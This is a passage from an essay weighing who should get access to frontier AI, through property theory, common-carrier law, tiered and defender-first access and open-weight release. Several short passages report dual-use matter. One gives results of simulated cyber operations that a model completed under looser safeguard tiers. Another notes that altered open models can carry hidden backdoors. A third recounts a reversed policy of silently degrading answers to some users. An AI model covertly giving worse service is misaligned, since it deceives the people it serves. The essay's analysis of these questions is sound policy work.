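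The limit is narrow, however. Nozick does not apply it to the harm a new competitor does to an existing seller, or to a medical researcher who makes a life-saving drug from ordinary chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher took nothing that other people needed, and without him there would be no drug. An AI company can argue that it is in the researcher's position. Whether it is right depends on what went into its models and what has happened to its customers since.

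Training on public text does not by itself trigger the limit, because others can still use the text. Authors whose books a company copied without permission may have a complaint of unjust taking, but the natural remedy is to pay them, not to serve Cursor. The limit would more plausibly apply if early developers bought exclusive rights to so much text that nobody else could train a good model, since Nozick says a person may not buy up piece by piece what he may not claim all at once.

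The water hole comparison suits computing capacity better than text, because two companies cannot run different models on the same chip at full capacity. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. A startup might claim that those companies have left it too little. SpaceX could hardly claim this, because it has its own data centres and, according to a report relayed by Clubic, Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month to use them.

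Public subsidy creates a different kind of claim. Nozick thought that a state that does more than protect people's rights is unjust, so he could say that taxpayers are owed a refund of the money the state took to fund AI research, but that would give them no right to use the models. If a government makes fair service a condition of a grant, a company that takes the money owes that service because it agreed to provide it. An unconditional grant creates no such duty on Nozick's theory, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared knowledge might support one.

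According to Brookings, hundreds of applications that depended on GPT-3.5 faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how programs connected to it. But Nozick would compare their developers' situation with how they would have fared if OpenAI had never built the model, and by that measure few are worse off. His limit would apply if dependence drove out the alternatives until a single supplier held something people could not live without. Cursor was far from that point because its users could switch to Claude or to Cursor's own models.

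Critics can reject the comparison and ask instead how much better off an excluded customer would be if OpenAI shared the model, since another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. Nozick ignores that possibility because the thing would not exist without its inventor, but he admits that this reason weakens with time, since someone else would probably have invented it later. He therefore favours a time limit on patents. This concession does little to help Cursor, because a patent stops other people from using an invention they might have made themselves, whereas OpenAI can keep its weights private without stopping anyone from building a similar model.

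### Common carriers and essential facilities

Rawls answered the Chamberlain argument by saying that people earn their property under public rules they know in advance. If Chamberlain knew the tax rate when he signed his contract, the tax takes nothing he was entitled to keep. The same reply can support a duty to serve, because a company that trains a model after the law imposes such a duty never had an unrestricted right to choose its customers.

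Common carriage is the oldest form of this duty. English courts required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods to serve anyone who could pay a reasonable price. A business took on the duty by offering its services to the public, whether or not it had a monopoly. A carrier who worked only for selected clients under individual contracts could refuse whom he liked. The US Congress passed rules against discrimination by railways in 1887 and extended them to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910.

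A common carrier can still treat customers differently if it has a good reason. A railway may charge less per tonne for a full wagon, which costs less per tonne to move. It discriminates unjustly if it charges two oil refiners different prices for the same service in similar circumstances, for example because it owns shares in one of them. It may refuse a customer when it has no room, when the customer will not pay or breaks reasonable rules, or when it does not carry that kind of goods. For AI, lawmakers would have to decide which discounts are just, because a ban on all price differences would stop a developer from giving free credits to volunteers who maintain public software.

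It is unclear whether OpenAI would count as a common carrier without a new law. Like a railway with a published timetable, it sells access to the public at standard prices, through an API that lets other programs send requests to its models. But it served Cursor under a custom contract, as a private carrier would.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have to justify the cutoff by how SpaceX was likely to run Cursor. The breaches it cited were by Twitter and xAI, and it praised Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together. But Twitter and xAI had since become part of SpaceX, so their conduct was some evidence of how SpaceX would run Cursor. A regulator would probably ask whether OpenAI could have protected itself with audits or limits on the use of its outputs. The December agreement suggests that it could, unless those safeguards depended on technical work that the companies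 had not finished in August.

The essential-facilities doctrine belongs to competition law and reaches fewer businesses, because it applies only to a company that controls something its competitors cannot do without. In 1912 the US Supreme Court considered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis, and required them to admit other railways on fair terms. A federal appeals court set out the usual test in 1983, when the long-distance company MCI wanted to connect to AT&T's local telephone networks. The excluded competitor must show that:

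1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. competitors cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied them its use;
4. it could feasibly have provided access.

The monopolist can still refuse for a legitimate business reason, such as a lack of capacity. American courts have become reluctant to use the doctrine. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine, though it did not reject it.

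Cursor would almost certainly lose under this test. OpenAI had no monopoly, SpaceX already had its own models, and 95% of Cursor's traffic went to models from other sources. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for chat and some agent tasks, though not for autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor. The result might change if one company's model became so much better than the rest that no coding tool could compete without it.

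### A neutrality rule for model providers

In May, before the sale, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposed barring providers of AI models from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. The duty would apply without proof of a monopoly. A provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it in another market, slow down competitors while speeding up its own applications, or use customers' data to build copies of their products. Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, and Tom Wheeler chaired the US communications regulator when it adopted net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others.

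One argument for a duty to serve without discrimination starts from a conflict of interest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell models to startups and also sell applications that compete with those startups. In Y Combinator's summer 2025 group, nine in ten startups had built their business around AI, and nearly all of those relied on these three companies. Nozick wrote that one benefit of private property is that someone with a new idea does not have to convince any one person or small group to try it. A startup loses some of that benefit if it can get the model it needs from only three companies, all of which compete with it.

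Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI makes $10 a month from each developer it serves through Cursor and would make $30 if the same developer used Codex instead. Cutting Cursor off is profitable if more than a third of those developers move to Codex. Any supplier with its own application can make the same calculation, and it may gain from a cutoff even if every developer ends up with a worse tool.

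Ramzanali and Wheeler's best example is Windsurf, another coding tool. Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a rival. The proposal would forbid this kind of refusal on competitive grounds.

The proposal gives no such clear answer on Cursor, because OpenAI said its reason was mistrust. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the consultancy IDC, says the withdrawal strengthened Codex, but a company can benefit from a decision it made for another reason. If the legal test were only motive, providers would learn to give acceptable reasons. A better rule would require the provider to show that it treats other customers with similar records the same way. OpenAI's refusal to supply new models would need the same justification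 as the cutoff, since a coding tool limited to last year's models gets worse service.

The proposal could also leave startups with fewer models to build on. If selling a model to the public brings a duty to serve competitors, a company can avoid the duty by offering only its own applications. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the largest developers to sell access, but that would restrict ownership much more than telling a company to treat its existing customers fairly. No such law applied to the Cursor dispute. Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest acting through Congress and state legislatures, or through the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which already restrains large platforms from favouring their own services. However, the European Commission had recently decided not to extend that act to generative AI.

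### Dangerous capabilities

A duty to serve everyone seems to conflict with keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. OpenAI raised safety in its statement on Cursor, saying that more capable models brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. A tool like Cursor also stands between a model's developer and its users, which can make misuse harder to detect. A company that had to prove its suspicions before refusing a customer might act too late.

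Supporters can reply that carriers never had to accept every cargo from every customer. The law could let an AI company refuse a request, or a whole class of customers, on safety grounds that it had published beforehand and applied to its own applications. OpenAI could require identity checks for cyber tools, for example, as long as Cursor's users and Codex's users faced the same checks. Safety would be a weak reason to deny Cursor the version of Astra that any ChatGPT subscriber could buy, unless OpenAI could show that access through Cursor was harder to monitor.

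Railways have had this argument about chlorine, a poisonous gas used to disinfect drinking water. Union Pacific did not want to carry some shipments over long distances because an accident could kill many people. In 2009 the US railway regulator ruled that it had to quote a price for them. The government already had safety rules for moving chlorine, and the railway could not replace them with its own judgement. A similar duty for AI would therefore need someone other than the provider to decide which safety concerns justify refusing a customer. It would also need a way to handle evidence against a customer that would help other attackers if published. The provider could perhaps show that evidence to the regulator in confidence.

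## Granting access by risk and need

The regulator that made Union Pacific carry chlorine relied on safety rules to limit the danger while the railway served everyone. Supporters of restricted access doubt that this would work for every AI capability, because if one user could kill millions of people, the good behaviour of all the others would not make up for it. These supporters would base access on how much harm an applicant might do with a system and how many people the applicant could protect.

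### When one user is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. A few people would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person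 in a million. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people whom the threat of punishment would not stop.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

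A technology's danger depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a virus that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Past trends can't rule out a new kind of weapon, but Hanson's objection means that anyone who restricts an AI system should show that this particular system makes mass harm easier, since a general fear of technology would justify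 restricting almost anything.

### Fifty users or two hundred

Suppose that every organisation with access to a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. The number is invented. With N organisations, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999^N.

This is about 5% for 50 organisations and 18% for 200. Roughly 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview before Anthropic's June expansion, and roughly 200 had it afterwards. With 2,000 organisations the chance would be 86%. The chance accumulates over years in the same way, so 50 organisations would have a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years.

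The calculation assumes that the organisations fail independently. If they all use the same company's servers, one flaw in its safeguards could expose every account on the same day. In the extreme case, where they all fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of a failure stays at 0.1% however many organisations there are, though the failure could be far worse. Imitation would instead raise the risk, and Bostrom expects a first attack to inspire others.

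It also assumes that every misuse does equal harm. That fits the virus, because a single release would be enough, but it fits most cyber-attacks poorly, since one attacker might close a clinic for a day while another shuts down a national power grid. When harms differ this much, the expected damage is a better guide than the chance of at least one incident. Expanding access from 50 to 200 users might quadruple the damage from misuse and still make people safer if the 150 new users, by repairing their own software, prevent more damage than they add.

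Vetting can lower the 0.1% figure. Two hundred organisations with a 0.01% chance each have a combined chance of about 2%, lower than the original fifty. But vetting works much better on a small group than on a whole population. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual worldwide would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 to 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or a hundred, or a hundred thousand. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six factors of ten, halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls in the narrow range between the halved total and the original one.

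Screening helps more while a technology is new and only specialists with rare equipment can use it. Bostrom suggests checking who works in certain biology laboratories. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. An AI company does something similar when it sells access to a model but keeps the weights.

He expects such measures to give the world more time. For the worst cases he describes a much harsher remedy, in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and officers watch for suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Anyone who dreads such surveillance has a strong reason to accept identity checks on a few AI systems now, if the checks would prevent a disaster that led governments to impose it.

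Restricting access does little, however, to reduce the risk from people who keep it. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a technology gives a decisive advantage to whichever power strikes first. Two ordinary governments could then destroy each other out of fear, even if no one from the apocalyptic residual was involved.

### Matching access to danger

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) turn this concern into a rule for all AI systems. Under their rule, the more capable and autonomous a system is, and the more harm it could do, the fewer people should have access to it and the more conditions they should have to meet.

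| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Broad at first, with registration and identity checks as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Work with the gravest consequences, for instance in defence or critical infrastructure | Vetted organisations, with a record of their use | Not public |

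An assessor would rate each system separately on four grounds: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would set the system's tier, so a developer could not get a powerful system into the learning tier by calling it a tutor. Within a tier, better evidence of safety would lead to wider access. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to assign the tiers, although developers mostly do this themselves today.

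The rule, read strictly, would have kept Fable 5 from the public because it was one of the most capable models in existence. Anthropic's filters left most customers with full use of the model, whereas restricting the whole system to an access tier would not. But filters can fail, so the strict rule is safer where a single failure would be catastrophic.

The risk formula covers the system and the controls on it, but not how well the rest of the world can defend itself. If every hospital repaired its software, a model that finds old flaws would be much less dangerous, but it would stay in the same tier unless somebody changed the thresholds.

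### Defenders first

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon base their approach on the state of the world's defences. In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restrictions on cyber-capable models to a quarantine, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure the disease. China's long Covid restrictions held the virus back, but many elderly people were still unvaccinated when the restrictions ended, and a wave of deaths followed.

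How much time defenders gain depends on how soon attackers get the same tools. Ee and Kraprayoon note that open-weight models have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. By these estimates, defenders have a year at most, so it matters a great deal who gets access first.

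Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of these partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, so one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic said it wanted to make the same level of capability generally available once its safeguards were strong enough, and hoped to give defenders a lasting advantage. OpenAI applied the same principle more loosely, admitting a wider range of vetted defenders and adjusting the safeguards to each group.

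### Who protects the most people?

Anthropic's figure measures how many people an attack could affect, not how many people access would protect. Suppose a software company has 100 million users and an excellent security team. Access might lower its yearly chance of a serious breach from 1% to 0.9%, which spares 100,000 people on average. For a hospital group with a million patients and old software, access might lower the chance from 30% to 10% and spare 200,000. These numbers are invented too, but they show how ranking by size can favour organisations that were already well protected. Ranking by size also counts a user who loses email for a day the same as a patient who loses emergency care.

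In practice, size counted heavily in who got access at the start. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that the launch partners were major technology firms, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. Most governments and central banks were left out, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which relays reporting by Rest of World. The June expansion corrected some of this, but the early partners kept an advantage. When Anthropic reorganised its programme in October, it moved them into the highest tier without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

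The tier makes a large difference. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. The ordinary safeguards stopped every run at the first prompt. The lowest tier's safeguards blocked the model in 46 of the 50 runs, and it completed the other four. The middle tier's safeguards never blocked the model, and it completed 34 runs. An independent researcher, however skilled, can join only the lowest tier.

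The best argument for giving the largest suppliers access first is that their fixes also reach organisations without access. But a hospital that runs all day cannot easily stop its systems to install every fix, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that faster discovery gives attackers more openings where flaws go unfixed. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 flaws by the end of July.

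Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about what they call "trailing-edge" organisations, such as hospitals, water utilities and port authorities. These hold sensitive data or run vital systems, but they spend too little on security and cannot match the salaries banks offer security staff. Many have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection within months, while training new staff takes years.

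### Help for those left out

Some critics think restriction is the wrong priority. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that security still depends on finding and repairing flaws before attackers exploit them, and that tiering access is not the best strategy. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise favours stronger systems, openness and distributed control over ever-tighter limits. Ee and Kraprayoon agree that stronger defences are the goal but think restriction gives people time to build them. However, if attackers catch up before the repairs are finished, restriction will have achieved little and the excluded defenders will have lost time.

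Supporters of restriction therefore owe help to the people it leaves exposed. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund cyber defence the way the United States funded Covid vaccines. Officials would identify the most exposed services, pay for tools that fit them and send engineers to install them. An American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment and software, with digital copies of hospitals for testing.

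Companies can also give people the results of a restricted model without giving them the model. In August Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic was also working with security firms to put Mythos inside tools that hospitals and utilities already use. This approach meets much of the need at far less risk, although customers must still pay for the scan and find somebody to review each repair.

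Cost could undo much of this. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the best ones. Free credits lower computing costs, but a water utility that lacks an engineer can't use them to hire one.

### When security is also good business

A company that limits access for security reasons may also want to protect its prices or keep a rival away. Outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart because, as Ee and Kraprayoon admit, restricting a model makes it harder to check the developer's claims about what it can do. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that treating access as a security matter takes it out of ordinary politics, where people expect debate, disclosure and oversight.

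The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic restricts access for security or for commercial advantage. It included Google, a direct competitor, among its first partners, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out, though Google also owns a stake in Anthropic. But Anthropic lets customers on its Team plan apply only for the lowest tier of cyber access, while those with Enterprise or developer accounts can apply for any tier. This rule could improve security, if Enterprise and developer accounts are easier to monitor, or it could be a way to increase sales.

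Published criteria make such rules easier to judge. If a company has to state the danger behind each limit, others can ask whether that danger justifies the limit. A company worried about hacking, for example, has little reason to refuse a competitor with excellent security, or to charge it more for the same checks. Vague criteria help less, because an applicant can hardly dispute whether it is "critical" in the way it can dispute whether it has suffered a breach in the past two years.

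### An end date

Restrictions that begin as temporary can last because each new model brings a new danger. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos would not be the last challenge of its kind. The company loosened its restrictions between April and October, but most people who want to do advanced security work with these models still need its approval. The next jump in capability could start the process again, with access limited to another short list.

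A time limit would force the developer to justify a restriction again. For example, the restriction could lapse after six months unless the developer showed that attackers still lacked the capability and that defenders were using the time. Anthropic's June forecast implies that rivals would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027. If one of them then releases a comparable model without safeguards, attackers can use that model, and withholding Mythos from defenders no longer protects anybody.

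This reasoning depends on defenders being able to catch up. They can repair software in days or months, but a new virus might spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine. Bostrom notes that if no protective technology is possible and the dangerous knowledge survives, the world remains permanently vulnerable. It would be reckless to let a restriction expire automatically on a model that could help design such a virus. When the deadline arrives, the developer should instead have to justify the restriction again, with current evidence about the danger and about who has been harmed by the lack of access.

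## Spreading capability through open models

Even if a restriction on an AI system comes up for review every six months, someone still decides who may use the system in the meantime. Supporters of open release want nobody to make that decision. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can switch off the copies. Open release therefore lets many people hold an AI system themselves, not just use it through a cheap subscription.

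### What holders have that users lack

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with the hospital's government. An order like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers in June might stop the developer from publishing its next model, but the hospital's copy would still work.

Holding a model's weights protects a user without anyone having to enforce that protection, unlike appeals and notice periods. This matters most to users with little influence over the supplier, such as a hospital in Malawi whose staff cannot vote in American elections and which has no cheap energy to bargain with. But the hospital still depends on the developer to release new models. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has long promoted open models, wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according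 to Fortune (2025).

Many holders can also check one another. In a later manifesto, quoted by Platformer, Zuckerberg wrote that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other". Competitors can test each other's claims and win over each other's customers. But having the same model doesn't give two companies the kind of powers over each other that a constitution gives the branches of a government, such as a legislature's power to refuse funding. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising AI systems but neglects the danger of losing control over them.

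People who hold their own copy of a model can also inspect it. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls that Anthropic had a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. A hospital with its own copy can keep one version and repeat the same tests every month, so nobody can change the model without the hospital knowing.

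Such tests don't reveal everything. In an essay for the news site Truthout, Scott points out that most open-weight releases leave out the complete training code and the details of the training data. Someone can also add a hidden backdoor to a model and pass the altered copy on. A hospital that holds the weights knows more about its model than a subscriber does, but it may still not know how the developer made it.

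### Howard's case against restriction

Jeremy Howard (2023), of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restricting models in the name of safety could make society less safe. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

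Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used for harm. A regulator who demands such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it. The developer's staff still have the full model, and can retrain it, study its workings and use it to build a better one.

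If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full model. Large companies can train their own, and criminals can steal one or bribe someone with access. Ambitious people can seek jobs in the AI companies or in the body that grants the licences, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. The public would have only the narrow service and no equal means of defending itself.

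Events since 2023 have supported only part of this argument. Howard assumed that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Konwinski now puts the full cost in the billions. The higher cost makes it harder for newcomers to get around a restriction, but it also means fewer companies have the best systems, as Howard feared. His term "narrow service" describes a security researcher's access to Fable 5 better than an accountant's, because Anthropic's filters rarely affect ordinary work.

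Howard would regulate how people use AI, but not how they develop it. Anyone who used a model to cause harm would be liable, and anyone who connected one to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection and sometimes pass safety checks. Liability does little to stop Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people whom punishment does not deter. Howard also proposes securing dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers, which would work against these people too if every machine were secured in time.

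### Buterin's programme of defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Howard's distrust of central control. According to Unchained, he complained of plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". But he doubts that spreading AI is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He means that people should speed up work on technologies that are more useful for defense than for attack, and choose ones that don't require a central authority.

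Buterin warns against pursuing only part of this programme. Spreading technology without improving defence may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but it leaves attackers with the advantage, so either a catastrophe follows or someone offers protection and stays in charge permanently. If people improve defence through central control, the central authority can cause the disaster itself. Buterin's example is Covid, which he says may have begun with research that several governments funded. He rejects the constant surveillance that Bostrom considered for the worst cases.

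Buterin would start with legal liability, mainly for users but also for the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over to cause a catastrophe. A power company that could be sued for leaving its computers open to attack would have a reason to secure them. If liability were not enough, he would add an emergency brake that stopped large AI chips unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The brake could cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reports that Buterin still preferred the brake to halting the construction of data centres.

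Each approval would cover every large chip or none, so the three bodies could not spare a favoured army or punish one country. This would remove their ability to single out individuals, one of the three powers that Pettit thinks make a state a dominator. But because all three must sign, any one of them could stop the world's large AI chips by refusing. Buterin treats the brake as temporary, because he expects a laptop to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. People would therefore have to use the delay to build defences.

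Buterin later also proposed making the spread of technology compulsory, according to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. This would address Zuckerberg's caution about future releases, since Meta could no longer choose to keep a technology to itself. But whoever enforced the rule would need power over the world's largest companies.

### The letter of July 2026

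By the summer of 2026, the argument for open models had much richer supporters. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and saw the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was considering a ban on Chinese models. The longer list of signatories in Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

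The signatories argue that open weights cut costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also consider closed models risky because outsiders cannot detect some of their failures.

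They ask for less than Howard did. They want organisations to run open models for most tasks and reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". They call for public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and for more computing power for startups and researchers. But they don't ask any company to publish its strongest model, so OpenAI and Google could sign and still keep theirs closed.

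Many signatories would profit from more open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out servers. Software companies such as Replit would have more models to choose from and could bargain for lower prices. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it had a commercial reason not to sign. These interests may explain why the signatories write at length about concentration among closed models and say nothing about how few companies dominate advanced chips, but they don't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

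### A commons for research

Konwinski, who wrote his essay the same summer, also has interests here. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter. But he rejects "openness at all costs" and accepts that advanced AI could help people to make biological weapons. He objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few private companies let them. He thinks the people who run those companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", which a republican could also say about Pettit's kindly master.

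Konwinski instead proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share large-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could look for flaws in AI systems without joining the companies that sell them. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes that limited resources would push researchers towards methods the companies overlook.

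In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier proposes instead that the government build AI, because it is large enough to pay for training. A government that trained its own model would depend less on private companies, whereas Konwinski's researchers would still need some companies to contribute. Both proposals raise the problem of who would choose the users. Konwinski does not explain how the commons would divide its computing among researchers. If its managers could refuse a critic without giving reasons, she would still need their permission to work at the frontier.

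### When everyone is armed

Republicans distrust the few companies that hold frontier AI systems, but their reasons would apply to every new holder as well. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued in *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) that people with equal power to harm one another can all be unfree. He applied this idea of mutual domination to gun control and nuclear deterrence. In terms of Pettit's definition, the argument runs as follows:

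1. You dominate me if you can interfere in my choices and I do not control that power.
2. Having the same power over you does not give me control of yours. I may be able to make you regret an attack, but you still decide whether to attack.
3. We can therefore dominate each other, even if neither of us is the stronger.
4. Giving everyone an equal power to harm others can make everyone less free, and taking it from everyone can make them freer.

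In a town where everyone carries a gun and the police can't prevent a shooting, nobody ranks above anybody else, so Kolodny's complaint about subordination has little force. But each resident is safe only as long as the others choose not to shoot. If a few residents were still unarmed, giving them guns would make everyone equal but would also increase the number of people who could kill. Two countries with enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other are in a similar position, even if neither ever launches one.

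Some republicans reject the third step. Lovett, for example, has treated an imbalance of power as part of what domination is. One might also say that I control your power if you know I would retaliate. But the threat of retaliation deters only people who fear it and expect their victim to find out who attacked, and carrying it out cannot protect someone who has already been shot.

Suppose that everyone in a town of 1,000 people holds a frontier model without safeguards that can break into any computer in town. Before, one company controlled everyone's access and so had power over 1,000 people. Now each resident is exposed to 999 others, which makes 999,000 relationships in which one person could attack another. The town is not necessarily worse off, because the company's power might have been greater or lasted longer, but residents who escape that power can still be at the mercy of their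 neighbours.

Howard would reply that most people use technology to create and protect. This is probably true, but a republican can't accept it as a full answer, because if Anthropic's good intentions don't make its customers free, the good intentions of 999 neighbours don't make a resident free either.

A better reply is that the law can control what people do with a model, as it controls what they do with cars. If the residents share control over the law and the police reliably catch attackers, their neighbours' power is no longer unchecked. The law works less well when an attacker is anonymous or lives abroad, and the police cannot delete every copy of the model used in an attack.

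People can also end this mutual domination by defending themselves. If everyone in town repairs their software before an attacker finds the flaws, the same model no longer lets anyone break in. Buterin's emphasis on defence therefore answers much of Schmidt's objection. The objection applies only to capabilities that people cannot yet defend themselves against, so it is no reason to withhold a model that drafts letters or translates medical records. Whether wider access to cyber-capable models would help attackers more than defenders is an empirical question.

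### Taking back a release

Because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of an open model, a hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer changes its mind. A gang that uses the model to attack hospitals can also keep its copy. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can warn people and publish a safer version, but the gang can still use the old one. If the developer instead delays release by a month, it can still publish afterwards. This is a strong reason to wait when a possible harm is grave and nobody has tested for it.

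Howard replies that keeping models closed can be just as hard to reverse. Companies that profit from a licensing system will defend it, and if they become powerful enough, later governments may be unable to end it. He also notes that thieves can copy closed weights, so a restriction does not guarantee that the developer keeps control of the model. But a thief has to succeed, whereas open release gives everyone a copy at once. A law can also make a restriction expire unless lawmakers renew it, which would limit the danger Howard describes while defenders prepare. He is right that such a deadline would mean little if the companies could block a vote against them.

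### Weights without enough chips

Publishing weights may also reduce dependence on large companies less than it seems to. Scott argues that training, adapting and running AI at scale still depends on a few suppliers, led by NVIDIA in chips and by Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing. All four signed the letter. A hospital that stops using Anthropic and runs an open model on Microsoft's servers depends on Microsoft instead.

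The exchange can still make the hospital freer. The hospital can move the same weights from Microsoft's servers to Amazon's, which it couldn't do with a closed model, and it can run smaller models on its own machines. Scott himself accepts that open weights may give organisations in poorer countries some real independence and make it easier to adapt AI to local languages.

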